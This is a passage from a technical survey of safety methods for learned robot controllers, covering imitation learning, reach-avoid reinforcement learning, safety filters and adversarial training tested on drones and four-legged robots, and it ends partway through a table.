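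They address the policy gap with Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL), which trains the copy to match the slopes of the expert's policy as well as its actions. Suppose an expert keeps a car on a centre line with the rule u = −2x, where x is the distance from the line, and every demonstration is exactly on the line. The expert's action is then always zero, so a policy that never steers would match it perfectly. Matching the slope of −2 teaches the copy to steer back to the line.

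The researchers add an adaptive controller, L1-DRAC, to address the uncertainty gap. The controller compares the machine's motion with the model's prediction, estimates the disturbance from the difference and counteracts it. In a simulation with four coordinates, TaSIL alone became unstable when the researchers added disturbances and model errors, but the gap stayed bounded with the adaptive controller.

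Both gaps have computable limits, provided that the disturbance has known limits on its growth and the expert's paths from different starting states converge at a known rate. The result limits only the average distance from the expert's path, so it does not rule out a collision if that path runs close to an obstacle.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, account for this concern during training. They consider all probability distributions whose root-mean-square distance from a demonstrated state is at most ρ, and train the copy on the worst of them. The expert never visited most of these nearby states, so they estimate its actions there from its action at the demonstrated state and the slope of its policy at that state.

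They also penalise actions that would bring the machine too close to an unsafe region. For a flat boundary, the required distance is

ρ / √(δ/n),

where δ is the tolerated risk and n is the number of boundaries. With ρ = 2 centimetres, a 10% risk and two boundaries, the machine should aim to stay about 9 centimetres away. The penalty encourages this distance but does not enforce it.

In simulations, a drone learned from ten demonstrations to fly in a circle that touched two boundaries. With standard TaSIL, the drone followed the circle in calm conditions but strayed from it under disturbances. The adaptive controller brought it closer to the circle, but it still entered the unsafe region. With the new training, it moved inwards near the boundaries and followed the expert closely elsewhere.

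Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by trial instead of deriving it from the guarantee for the adaptive controller. The correct ρ depends on the learned policy, which in turn depends on the ρ used in training, so they leave computing both together to future work.

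## A drone overtaking another and reinforcement learning for safety

Imitation learning needs an expert, but reinforcement learning does not. The policy tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer actions that lead to higher rewards. The usual objective is the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

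Safety depends on the worst moment of a run, so an engineer who trains a policy on a sum of rewards has to add a penalty for failure and guess how large it should be. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested the effect of this penalty in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simulated particle that moved steadily upwards and could only steer left or right around obstacles. The particle earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target. With a collision penalty of 1, the policy learned the task reasonably well, but its paths often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than a policy trained on the worst moment of each run.

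On a second course with two thin obstacles, the sum-based policy hit them when starting from central positions, while the other policy succeeded from nearly every position where success was possible. The comparison was not quite even. The sum-based training used a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 0.9999 for the other, so it gave less weight to collisions further in the future.

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs, such as 1 for every collision, below a budget. Ganai and colleagues object that choosing the budget takes tuning or prior knowledge of the task, and that any budget above zero permits some violations. With a budget of 0.01 and no discounting, for example, one run in a hundred may end in a collision. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that accumulated costs do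 not directly express the probability of reaching a target safely.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

Without a final time step, the recursion for the safety value becomes

V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) ),

where x′ = f(x,u,d) is the next state. This equation can have several solutions. Suppose the margin is 2 metres in every state, so the true value is 2 everywhere. A network that outputs −100 everywhere also satisfies the equation, because the smaller of 2 and −100 is −100, and training would never correct it. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by working backwards from a final step at which the value is known, so their method doesn't need a discount factor.

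For problems without a final step, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted safety update. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with a disturbance. When the next state is certain once the control and disturbance are known, it reads

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) ).

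We can read the discount factor γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run stops now and the smallest margin is the current one. If it continues, the old recursion applies.

With γ = 0.9, the wrong value of −100 becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.8 after one update and −80.6 after two. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, an update shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Because of this property, called contraction, repeated updates lead to the same solution from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, notes that this solution approaches the ordinary safety value as γ approaches 1.

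A short example with invented numbers shows the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a drone passes through five states, clips an obstacle in the third, and then flies clear. Ordinary reinforcement learning sums rewards, and here the reward is the margin. The example assumes that the discount factor is 0.9, the target in the last state is the margin, and the network's values for later states are already correct.

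| State | Margin (m) | Target from the sum of rewards | Target from the undiscounted minimum | Target from the discounted safety update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.58 | −0.5 | −0.015 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.09 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4.54 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.60 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For instance, the second target from the discounted update is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Under the sum, the first state has the highest target, although the drone is two steps from a collision. A collision penalty of 10 would lower that target to −0.52, but a longer comfortable flight after the collision could make it positive again.

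However, discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe. The first state's target is only just negative. With γ = 0.8 it would be 0.44, and the network would learn that the state is safe. With γ = 0.99 it would be −0.45, close to the true value of −0.5. Researchers therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training.

### The reach-avoid update

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues extended the update to tasks with a target. If r(x) is positive inside the target, their update in this report's signs, with a disturbance added, is

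V(x) = (1 − γ) min( l(x), r(x) ) + γ min( l(x), max( r(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) ) ).

Discounting is conservative here, because a run that stops now succeeds only if the machine is already in the target. For systems without a disturbance, the resulting reach-avoid set provably contains no state from which the task is impossible and grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1.

The proof applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. In the paper's tests, the rates of false predictions of success were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three coordinates, and 20% for a lunar lander with six. Simulating the learned policy from each state and using the outcome instead of the network's prediction could eliminate these errors for the cars, but this requires an accurate simulator.

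Li, Lee and colleagues, in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, put the discount factor in a different place:

V(x) = min( l(x), max( r(x), γ × max over u of min over d of V(x′) ) ).

This update is also a contraction. Multiplying a positive value by γ shrinks it but keeps it positive, so in theory the states with positive values are exactly the true reach-avoid set for any γ between 0 and 1. This removes the need to train repeatedly with larger and larger discount factors.

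Suppose a machine reaches its target in the fourth state of a run, with a safety margin of 2 throughout and r equal to −3, −2, −1 and 0.5 in the four states. With γ = 0.9, the update by Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues gives the first state a value of −0.20, which wrongly predicts failure. The newer update gives the same state a value of 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36.

### Why continuity matters

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two states, for some fixed number L. The undiscounted reach-avoid value can break this rule. Li and colleagues give an example with one coordinate:

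x(k+1) = 1.01 x(k) + 0.01( u(k) + d(k) ).

The control ranges from −1 to 1 and the disturbance from −0.5 to 0.5. The target is x < −1, and x must stay above −2. The control can bring x into the target from any start between −2 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, the system's own growth and the worst disturbance are together at least as strong as the control, so x never reaches the target. The undiscounted value therefore drops from about 0.5 to −1.5 at x = 0.5.

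The new function removes the jump. A start just below 0.5 needs so many steps to reach the target that discounting reduces its value almost to zero, the value on the other side of 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that the new function is Lipschitz continuous if γ × L_f < 1, where L_f is the most that the next state can change per unit change in the current one. In the example, L_f is 1.01, so the condition holds when γ is below 0.9901.

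Neural networks fit a jump badly, as with the ACAS Xu scores. Here, the jump lies on the boundary of the reach-avoid set, where an error can change the predicted outcome from failure to success. In the experiments, training errors fell quickly when the discount factor satisfied the condition.

A very small γ is also a problem because it can shrink the starting value far below a typical network error. If a machine reaches a value of 0.5 after 15 steps, its starting value is 0.000015 with γ = 0.5 and 0.23 with γ = 0.95. Li and colleagues found that 0.95 worked well in both of their test problems. A smaller γ led to faster arrival at the target but could make the learned set too small.

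### Overtaking on the way to a gate

In the main test, two Crazyflie drones fly towards the same gate, and the one behind has to overtake. Each drone has three position and three velocity coordinates, so the combined state has 12. The model treats each drone as a point whose acceleration is its control. The overtaking drone can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The other drone flies to the gate under a standard controller, but a disturbance can make its acceleration differ from the expected value by up to 0.1 m/s².

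The overtaking drone reaches its target when it is ahead of the other drone, is moving faster towards the gate, and is within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre line both sideways and vertically. Until then, it has to stay inside a funnel that narrows towards the gate. It must also avoid the air pushed down by the other drone's propellers, which means staying at least 0.45 metres away horizontally when the two are at equal height, and at least 0.63 metres away when it is one metre lower.

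Li and colleagues trained a value network, a control policy and a disturbance policy that acts as an opponent. They compared the control policy with three constrained reinforcement learning methods. Two of these, DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, penalise violations using a weight adjusted during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead limits each change to the policy, aiming to improve the reward while keeping violations within a set limit. The second test was a simulated highway, described by ten coordinates, on which a car had to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic.

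The table gives the share of runs that reached the target safely under random disturbances. The last two rows use starting states certified by a method described below.

| Task and starting states | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, learned reach-avoid set | 62.8% | 80.1% | did not converge | 88.9% |
| Highway, learned reach-avoid set | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
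| Drones, certified set | 96.7% | 99.5% | did not converge | 100% |
| Highway, certified set | 91.1% | 88.5% | 94.5% | 100% |

The new method did best in every row, but the starting states favoured it. These states came from sets in which its own value network predicted success or its policy had passed certification. The other policies may succeed from states outside these sets, but the table does not include those successes. Random disturbances are also milder than the worst case the new method trained against.

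The most important drone result for safety is that one in nine runs starting in the learned set failed, even under random disturbances. The network had predicted success from every state in that set, so its predictions are not reliable enough without a further check.

### Two certificates

Both certificates start with a simulated run of the learned policy without disturbance. The computer records the controls and checks whether they would also work from every nearby starting state and under every allowed disturbance. This check does not use the value network. If the policy is poor, the check can reject a safe state, but it still cannot accept an unsafe one.

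The first certificate uses Lipschitz bounds. Suppose the real run starts within a distance a of the simulated one, and the disturbance is never larger than b. After t steps, the two runs are at most

Δ(t) = Lᵗ a + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) M b

apart, where L and M are the most that the next state can change per unit change in the state and in the disturbance. The certificate subtracts the largest effect that this distance could have on the safety margin and on r. If the margin stays positive until a step at which r is also positive, the whole ball of starting states passes.

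The bound grows quickly. With the invented values a = 0.1, L = 1.05 and Mb = 0.01, it is 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.10 after 30. Li and colleagues used a horizon of 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway.

The second certificate uses second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently. It encloses the possible states at each step in a shape built from linear upper and lower bounds on the motion, rather than in a ball. The computer then searches this shape for the state with the smallest safety margin and the state closest to missing the target. If both states are acceptable, the starting ball passes.

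This certificate can be less cautious than the first, but it takes longer to compute. It also requires replacing the true target with a flat-faced shape inside it, and the true allowed region with a region inside it described by quadratic functions. Both certificates depend on the disturbance bound, the motion limits and the model being correct. Both were fast enough to run ten times per second.

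Checking one ball is quick, but covering a large region can take a huge number of them. A 12-dimensional box with sides of length 1, for example, needs at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1. The certificates are therefore more practical for checking the area around the current state during flight than for certifying the whole state space in advance.

They also depend on the disturbance being small, because the controls do not react to it. A constant disturbance of 0.1 m/s² changes the distance between the drones by 0.2 metres in two seconds. A disturbance of 1 m/s², as strong as the overtaking drone's own control, would change it by 2 metres, so a certificate based on fixed controls would probably fail.

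### The hardware test

Li and colleagues then flew the real drones from 50 starting states in the region certified by the second method. The overtaking drone succeeded from all 50 when the battery was full and the motion-capture system worked. Li and colleagues excluded as outliers a few other flights that crashed because batteries were low or natural light disrupted the cameras.

Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to flights without sensor failures or weak motors. Excluding crashes caused by these faults is reasonable in a test of the certificate, which does not cover them. But a user of the drone would count those crashes as failures, so the result is weak evidence about the reliability of the whole system.

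A machine that can reach a target safely may still be unable to stay there. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, address tasks such as an air taxi hovering above its landing pad. They first learn the part of the target where the machine can remain indefinitely, then train a reach-avoid policy to reach that part.

The first step shows a drawback of multiplying the next value by γ. When a task has no end, the smallest discounted margin of a run that stays safe forever is zero, so every safe state has a value of zero. A state that leads to failure after many steps has a value just below zero, so a network can easily confuse the two. In the second step, Chenevert and colleagues replace the zeros with the margin inside the target, to give the policy an incentive to reach the target.

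### Average success and the size of the safe set

A policy can have an excellent average score but fail in every rare, difficult situation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) shows this with a small falling game. The player starts in an easy region 90% of the time, in a region where failure is inevitable 9.99% of the time, and in a hard but solvable region 0.01% of the time. A policy that always fails in the hard region lowers its average success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, even if that region makes up half of the safe set (the states from which the player can avoid failure).

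Training on the worst starting conditions does not solve the problem either. Every policy fails in those conditions, so they provide no information about which policy is better. The training should cover only feasible conditions, those in which some policy can stay safe, but finding them means solving the original reachability problem.

So and colleagues therefore look for the largest set of conditions in which a single policy can always avoid failure. A condition can include the starting state, the dynamics and the failure set, so it might describe a car's initial speed and the grip of the road. It stays fixed during a run, and the policy receives it as an input.

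The reward is −1 for entering the failure set, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The rewards add up to 0 for a safe run and −1 for a failed one, so here the sum represents safety exactly and ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. Unlike the safety value, this reward does not measure how close a safe run came to failure.

### Searching for feasible conditions during training

The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, learns a classifier that predicts which conditions are feasible. Because the motion has no randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible. A failed run doesn't prove that the condition is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded. The classifier therefore trains on half recent runs and half stored examples of conditions in which a run was safe.

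Suppose the current policy, which still acts partly at random, succeeds in 20% of runs from a condition it has solved before. If the condition is equally common in both halves of the data, the classifier should learn a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the condition still counts as feasible. An impossible condition never produces a safe run, so its probability should be zero.

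New training runs then start from three sources:

- 88% explore conditions that the classifier does not yet consider feasible.
- 10% rehearse conditions that earlier runs had solved but that the current policy was likely to fail.
- 2% come from the original distribution.

So and colleagues compared the method with eight others. Domain randomisation samples conditions from a fixed distribution. RARL trains an adversary to choose hard ones. VDS favours conditions on which value networks disagree, and PLR replays conditions that seem most useful for learning. PAIRED, FARR and ACCEL seek conditions with a large estimated gap between the current policy and the best possible one, while SFL favours those in which the policy succeeds only some of the time.

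The tests included a hopping robot on two platforms, a car among traffic and a pair of aircraft with a 36-coordinate state. To compare coverage, So and colleagues treated a condition as feasible if any method had stayed safe in it. The new method covered close to 100% of feasible conditions in all five main environments. Among the difficult conditions, which domain randomisation never solved, it covered over 50% more than the best existing method. In the harder environments, the other methods fell short of it by 40% to 90% on this measure.

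The figure of nearly 100% counts only conditions that at least one method solved, and in most environments the new method was the only one to solve many of the difficult conditions. The figure therefore does not show that the method found almost the entire safe set. Its advantage over the other methods is more informative. RARL had the second-best coverage of difficult conditions in three of the five environments, but it also failed in more of the conditions that domain randomisation had solved than any other method did.

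The gains came largely from where the training runs started. On the circular road, the car rarely had to overtake through a tight gap. The new method trained on this situation far more often than VDS did, and its policy overtook safely while the VDS policy crashed. For the hopping robot, the new method eventually started a third of its training runs near the gap between the platforms. Removing the exploration runs greatly reduced coverage, and removing the rehearsal runs made training unstable.

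So and colleagues do not prove that the method converges, because their theory needs assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. The classifier also depends on there being no randomness. A car that stays on an icy road once shows that the road is manageable, but a drone in random gusts may survive by luck, so one safe flight would not prove that the condition is feasible.

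## A walking robot pulled by people and training against an adversary

In Feasibility-Guided Exploration, each condition stays fixed during a run. But a person pulling on a walking robot can change the force at any moment, and may pull hardest just as the robot lifts a foot. Adversarial training prepares a policy for this by treating safety as a game between two networks. One controls the robot, and the other chooses the disturbance, within a stated bound, and gains whatever the controller loses.

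### ISAACS: two networks and a critic

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, use the smallest safety margin during a run as the score of the game. Its sign gives the winner, and its size shows how close the game was. A single control policy has to hold up against every disturbance policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. Play games in a simulator. At each time step, record the state, both networks' actions, the next state and its safety margin.
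2. Train a third network, the critic, to predict the final score from a state and a pair of actions. Its targets come from the discounted safety update.
3. Adjust the control network towards actions for which the critic predicts higher scores, and the disturbance network towards actions for which it predicts lower ones.
4. Play saved versions of the two networks against each other, rank them and keep the best.

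Hsu and colleagues call the ranking in the last step a leaderboard. It is useful because a network can become weaker against old opponents while it adapts to the current one.

The trained policy has no guarantee, so Hsu and colleagues treat it as an "untrusted oracle" and check its plans during operation. Like model predictive shielding, their safety filter simulates one step of the task policy followed by a backup, here the learned safety policy. The filter computes regions around this path that contain every state the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance while trying to follow the path, then enlarges them by the robot's size. If all the regions are free of obstacles, the robot takes the task policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the last path that passed the check.

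Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car with five coordinates, few enough for a grid solver to compute the true worst disturbance. The filter prevented every failure against that disturbance. Without the check, the learned policy and value did well in most runs but failed in some.

The filter was cautious because its regions must cover every possible disturbance. It overrode the task policy five times as often as an ideal filter based on the grid solution. The test problem was also small. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists ISAACS with five coordinates and an adversarial disturbance. The survey's largest problem for a learned method had 112 coordinates but no disturbance.

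### Simulating the game before each action

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extended ISAACS to four-legged robots with 36 state coordinates and 12 controls. Earlier safety filters for walking robots used simplified models that are accurate only near a steady gait, and a strong pull can take the robot far from that gait.

Safety now becomes a reach-avoid problem. The robot must reach a stable stance within a fixed number of steps without falling first. Once there, a separate policy can keep it standing indefinitely, so winning this short game is enough for lasting safety. With l as the safety margin and r as the target margin, the score is

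max over τ of min( r(x_τ), the smallest l(x_s) up to step τ ).

Training works much as in ISAACS, and Nguyen and colleagues again keep a leaderboard of the strongest policies. In operation, the gameplay filter simulates one match before it accepts an action. The match starts with the proposed action, and then the learned safety policy plays against the learned disturbance. The table shows two such matches with invented numbers.

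| Simulated step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small turn, safety margin | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Small turn, target margin | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sharp turn, safety margin | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Sharp turn, target margin | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

After the small turn, the robot reaches the stance safely and the score is 0.04, so the filter accepts the action. After the sharp turn, the target margin also becomes positive, but the robot has already failed at step 3. The score is −0.02, so the filter uses the safety policy's action instead.

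Simulating one match takes far less computation than computing regions that cover every disturbance, and it makes the filter less cautious. Nguyen and colleagues justify it by the principle that a strategy that beats the strongest opponent also beats all others. But the learned opponent only approximates the strongest one. If it has never learned to pull from the left, winning the simulated match doesn't show that the robot can withstand pulls from the left. The gameplay filter therefore lacks the proof that the ISAACS filter provides.

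Nguyen and colleagues trained the filter entirely in simulation, using an ordinary physics engine and the manufacturers' robot models. They then used it on two physical four-legged robots with different builds and sensors. The filter was more effective than existing methods when people tugged at the robots and when the terrain differed from the model.

### Why two learners can go round in circles

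A robot that learns to lean right against pushes from the right becomes easy to push over from the left. The disturbance network then learns to push from the left, the controller learns to lean left, and the disturbance network switches sides again. Each network keeps improving against its current opponent, but the controller never learns to stand upright.

An invented formula shows when this happens. Let u be the lean, d the push, and

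J = u² + 3ud + d²/2

the safety score, which the controller raises and the disturbance lowers. For a fixed push, leaning far enough always pays, because of the u² term. But the disturbance's best reply to a lean of u is d = −3u, which brings the score down to −3.5u². Against an opponent that replies, the best lean is therefore zero.

If both players follow the slope of J in small steps and at the same rate, their choices spiral outwards from zero. If the disturbance learns more than twice as fast as the controller, the choices spiral inwards and settle at zero. A fast disturbance stays close to its best reply, so the controller learns from a score close to the one it would get against that reply.

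Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, use this difference in learning rates and add a second change, which concerns the critic. The control and disturbance networks learn from the critic's predictions, so a change to the critic also changes both policies. Ordinary training ignores this effect when it updates the critic. MAGICS includes it. If ω, θ and ψ are the weights of the critic, control and disturbance networks, and L is the critic's prediction error, the critic follows the total slope

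dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω)(∂L/∂θ) + (dψ/dω)(∂L/∂ψ).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the critic. The other two are its indirect effects through the responses of the control and disturbance networks. The critic acts as a Stackelberg leader, which in game theory is a player who moves first and anticipates how the others will respond.

Wang and colleagues calculate how each policy responds to a small change in the critic by requiring that the policy remain a best reply. With SAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind ISAACS, an update then takes 10.5 times as much computation as usual. An approximation reduces the factor to 1.8.

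They prove that training converges to a minimax solution, where no small change to either network improves its objective once the disturbance's response is taken into account. The proof requires the networks to start close enough to such a solution, which nobody can check in advance for a large network.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested the policies of different methods against each other on an upright pendulum. With A2C, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, the MAGICS controller won 74.6% of games against the ordinary method's disturbance, while the ordinary controller won 53.0%. With SAC, the MAGICS controller won 80.75% against the ordinary disturbance and the ordinary controller won 80.25%. Against the stronger MAGICS disturbance, they won 66.5% and 61.25%, respectively. MAGICS's advantage was much smaller with SAC, which Wang and colleagues later used for the walking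 robot.

### Pulls of more than 120 newtons

The robot was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged machine with 36 state coordinates and a motor at each of its 12 joints. Its controller used joint and motion sensors but no camera. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, each for 1.5 million steps with simulated tugging forces of up to 50 newtons. They then put each policy in a safety filter and measured the force as a person pulled the robot from different directions.

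The MAGICS robot stayed on its feet for the full 25 seconds, through pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. The ISAACS robot fell, although the pulls on it peaked below 120 newtons. ISAACS was the only baseline, and Wang and colleagues do not state the number of trials.

If each policy was tested only once, the comparison is weak evidence that they differ. Two policies that each survive half of such tests would produce this result one time in four. After a single successful test, the 95% upper confidence bound on a policy's failure rate is 95%. The test does show that a policy trained with forces of up to 50 newtons can survive some pulls more than twice as strong.

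The pulls are also hard to compare, since a person cannot repeat one exactly. Peak force is not enough to compare them because a pull's effect also depends on its duration and timing. A pull of 120 newtons for a tenth of a second transfers less momentum than one of 50 newtons for half a second, and either is more dangerous when the robot has few feet on the ground.

### Falls that ordinary tests missed

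People are also poor at finding the worst disturbance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated ANYmal, another four-legged robot. The volunteers used joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to change its sideways and turning commands. Only three made it fall, and their attacks averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary with the same powers took 1.4 seconds, although it had no access to the joint readings and could act only five times a second.

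The robot in this contest used a simple controller that walked without seeing the ground. In ordinary push tests, Shi and colleagues applied a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. Random pushes missed this weakness because they rarely form the most harmful sequence.

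They then attacked a much stronger controller, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. This time the adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

- walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second;
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own tilt;
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet.

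Each could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. No single kind caused a fall, but every combination of two or three did. Ordinary tests that vary one factor at a time would have missed these failures.

Shi and colleagues repeated an attack that combined commands and tilt errors on the physical robot. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, and they stopped the test just before it fell. With tilt errors of at most 2 degrees, it stayed up in simulation and in reality. The limit of 3 degrees is realistic, since the robot's actual tilt errors reached nearly 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. It is much less clear how often such errors would coincide with harmful commands by chance.

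Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, with smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors. When they had the adversary maximise the reverse of the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall, because most of that reward was for following commands and moving smoothly. They also penalised abrupt changes in the adversary's output, because an unrestricted adversary switched between extreme values, unlike any real sensor error.

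To repair the stronger controller, the researchers trained it further with the learned adversary in 5% of the simulated runs and random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries could no longer make it fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average error in following speed commands hardly changed, rising by less than 0.01 metres per second on flat ground, stairs and random stones, and falling slightly on rough terrain.

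But fixing one weakness can leave others. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the simple controller with pushes from the front and back only. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After the controller was trained against that attack, a second adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. The controller was protected on both sides only after another round of training. Each adversary tends to settle on one kind of attack, so a failed attack does not prove that the controller has no weakness.

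### Attack and defence against a human opponent

In the pulling tests, the robot only had to stay on its feet. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reports trials in which a Go2 also had to outmanoeuvre a person. One player attacks, trying to reach a line before time runs out, and the other defends the line. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

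The S2C method trains safety and tactics separately. MAGICS first trains a critic and a safety policy against a worst-case opponent, and together these form a filter. The filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's choice among those the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, it uses the safety policy. The task policy then learns the game with this filter in place and keeps it during real matches.

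Wu and colleagues prove that this separation has no disadvantage in an ideal case. If both players have perfect filters, which block exactly the unsafe actions, and play optimally in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The proof does not cover the physical trials, because the learned filter is imperfect and a human opponent might not play safely.

Four methods that train safety and tactics together served as baselines for S2C. Early termination ends a training run when the robot commits a violation, and a reward penalty subtracts from the robot's reward instead. The other two, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, keep violations within a set limit. Each method played ten trials in each role, and a trial counted as safe if the robot committed no violation.

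| Method | Safe, attacking | Reached the line | Safe, defending | Held the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 80% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Early termination | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Reward penalty | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| CPO | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

CPO's perfect safe rate in defence is misleading, because its robot wandered across the field and never challenged the attacker. As an attacker, it committed a violation in every trial.

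S2C had two more safe runs than early termination in attack and one more in defence. If the two methods were equally safe in attack, S2C would have a lead this large by chance about three times in ten. Its larger attack lead over the reward penalty would occur by chance only about once in 30 times. S2C's safe rate in attack is also uncertain, since eight safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. Even with the filter, the robot committed a violation in three of its 20 trials.

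The person moved fastest against S2C, with an average peak speed of 2.14 metres per second when the robot attacked and 2.40 when it defended. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that S2C faced the hardest opposition. Part of the difference may arise because a robot that fails early gives the person less time to reach a high speed.

Simulation provided much larger samples, with 31,200 games of the attack-and-defence version for each method. S2C won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. Early termination came second, winning 68.1% and staying safe in 69.7%. When Wu and colleagues added the filter to the early-termination policy only after training, its win rate fell to 46.0% and its safe rate hardly changed. They explain that such policies keep outputting unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. A policy trained with the filter learns tactics that seldom trigger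 it.

### Three ways to choose the disturbance

A learned opponent, such as the one in ISAACS or MAGICS, can work with the full model of a robot, but it adds a second network that may learn badly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present HJARL in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*. This method computes the opponent from a simpler model instead of learning it.

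For a drone with 12 coordinates, the method keeps only the six that describe orientation and rotation, which are few enough for a grid solver to handle. It solves this smaller problem for 21 disturbance limits, from zero to twice the strength of the control. The slopes of each solution give the worst disturbance for any orientation and rotation. Each training run uses one of the 21 solutions, with weak disturbances favoured at first and stronger ones later. The opponent that applies these disturbances does not learn, so the controller does not have to keep up with an opponent that adapts to it.

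Hu and colleagues compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO), with RARL, which trains against one learned adversary, and with RAP, which trains against several. The table gives the average number of steps before a crash, over 30 runs of at most 1,000 steps each.

| Test disturbance | HJARL | PPO | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the simpler model | 702 | 287 | 253 | 257 |
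| Random at every step | 901 | 968 | 738 | 802 |
| Constant | 677 | 638 | 313 | 675 |

HJARL's large advantage appears only against the kind of disturbance it trained with. Under random disturbances, PPO without an adversary did better. The results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations up to about 450 steps.

Hu and colleagues also ran games between two small wheeled robots, a defender and an attacker, from starting positions where the defender can in theory win. The HJARL defender caught a computer-controlled attacker in six of seven games and a human-controlled one in four of seven. The RAP defender caught them in five and three games, and the RARL defender in four and two. Differences of one or two games in seven could easily be due to chance.

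A simpler model also limits which disturbances the opponent can choose. The drone's orientation model includes twisting forces but not a gust that carries the drone sideways. For a walking robot, a model small enough to solve on a grid would have to leave out most of the joints.

So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, change the disturbance's objective. Instead of making the safety margin as small as possible within a fixed force limit, it tries to cause a failure with the least total effort. LEAP, short for Least-Effort Adversarial Potential, is the value of a state under this objective:

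LEAP(x) = the smallest possible sum over time of the disturbance's effort, from state x until failure.

The robot follows a fixed fallback policy throughout. Effort can be the size of the disturbance or the square of that size. The value is zero if the fallback fails without any disturbance, and infinite if no disturbance can make it fail.

Two drones beside a wall show how this changes the ranking of states. Suppose the rotors can accelerate a drone away from the wall at 1 m/s², and the fallback always does so. Effort is the acceleration caused by the wind multiplied by its duration, in metres per second. The worst-case margin in the table assumes that the wind never accelerates a drone by more than 0.5 m/s².

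| Drone | Distance from wall | Speed away from wall | Worst-case margin | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
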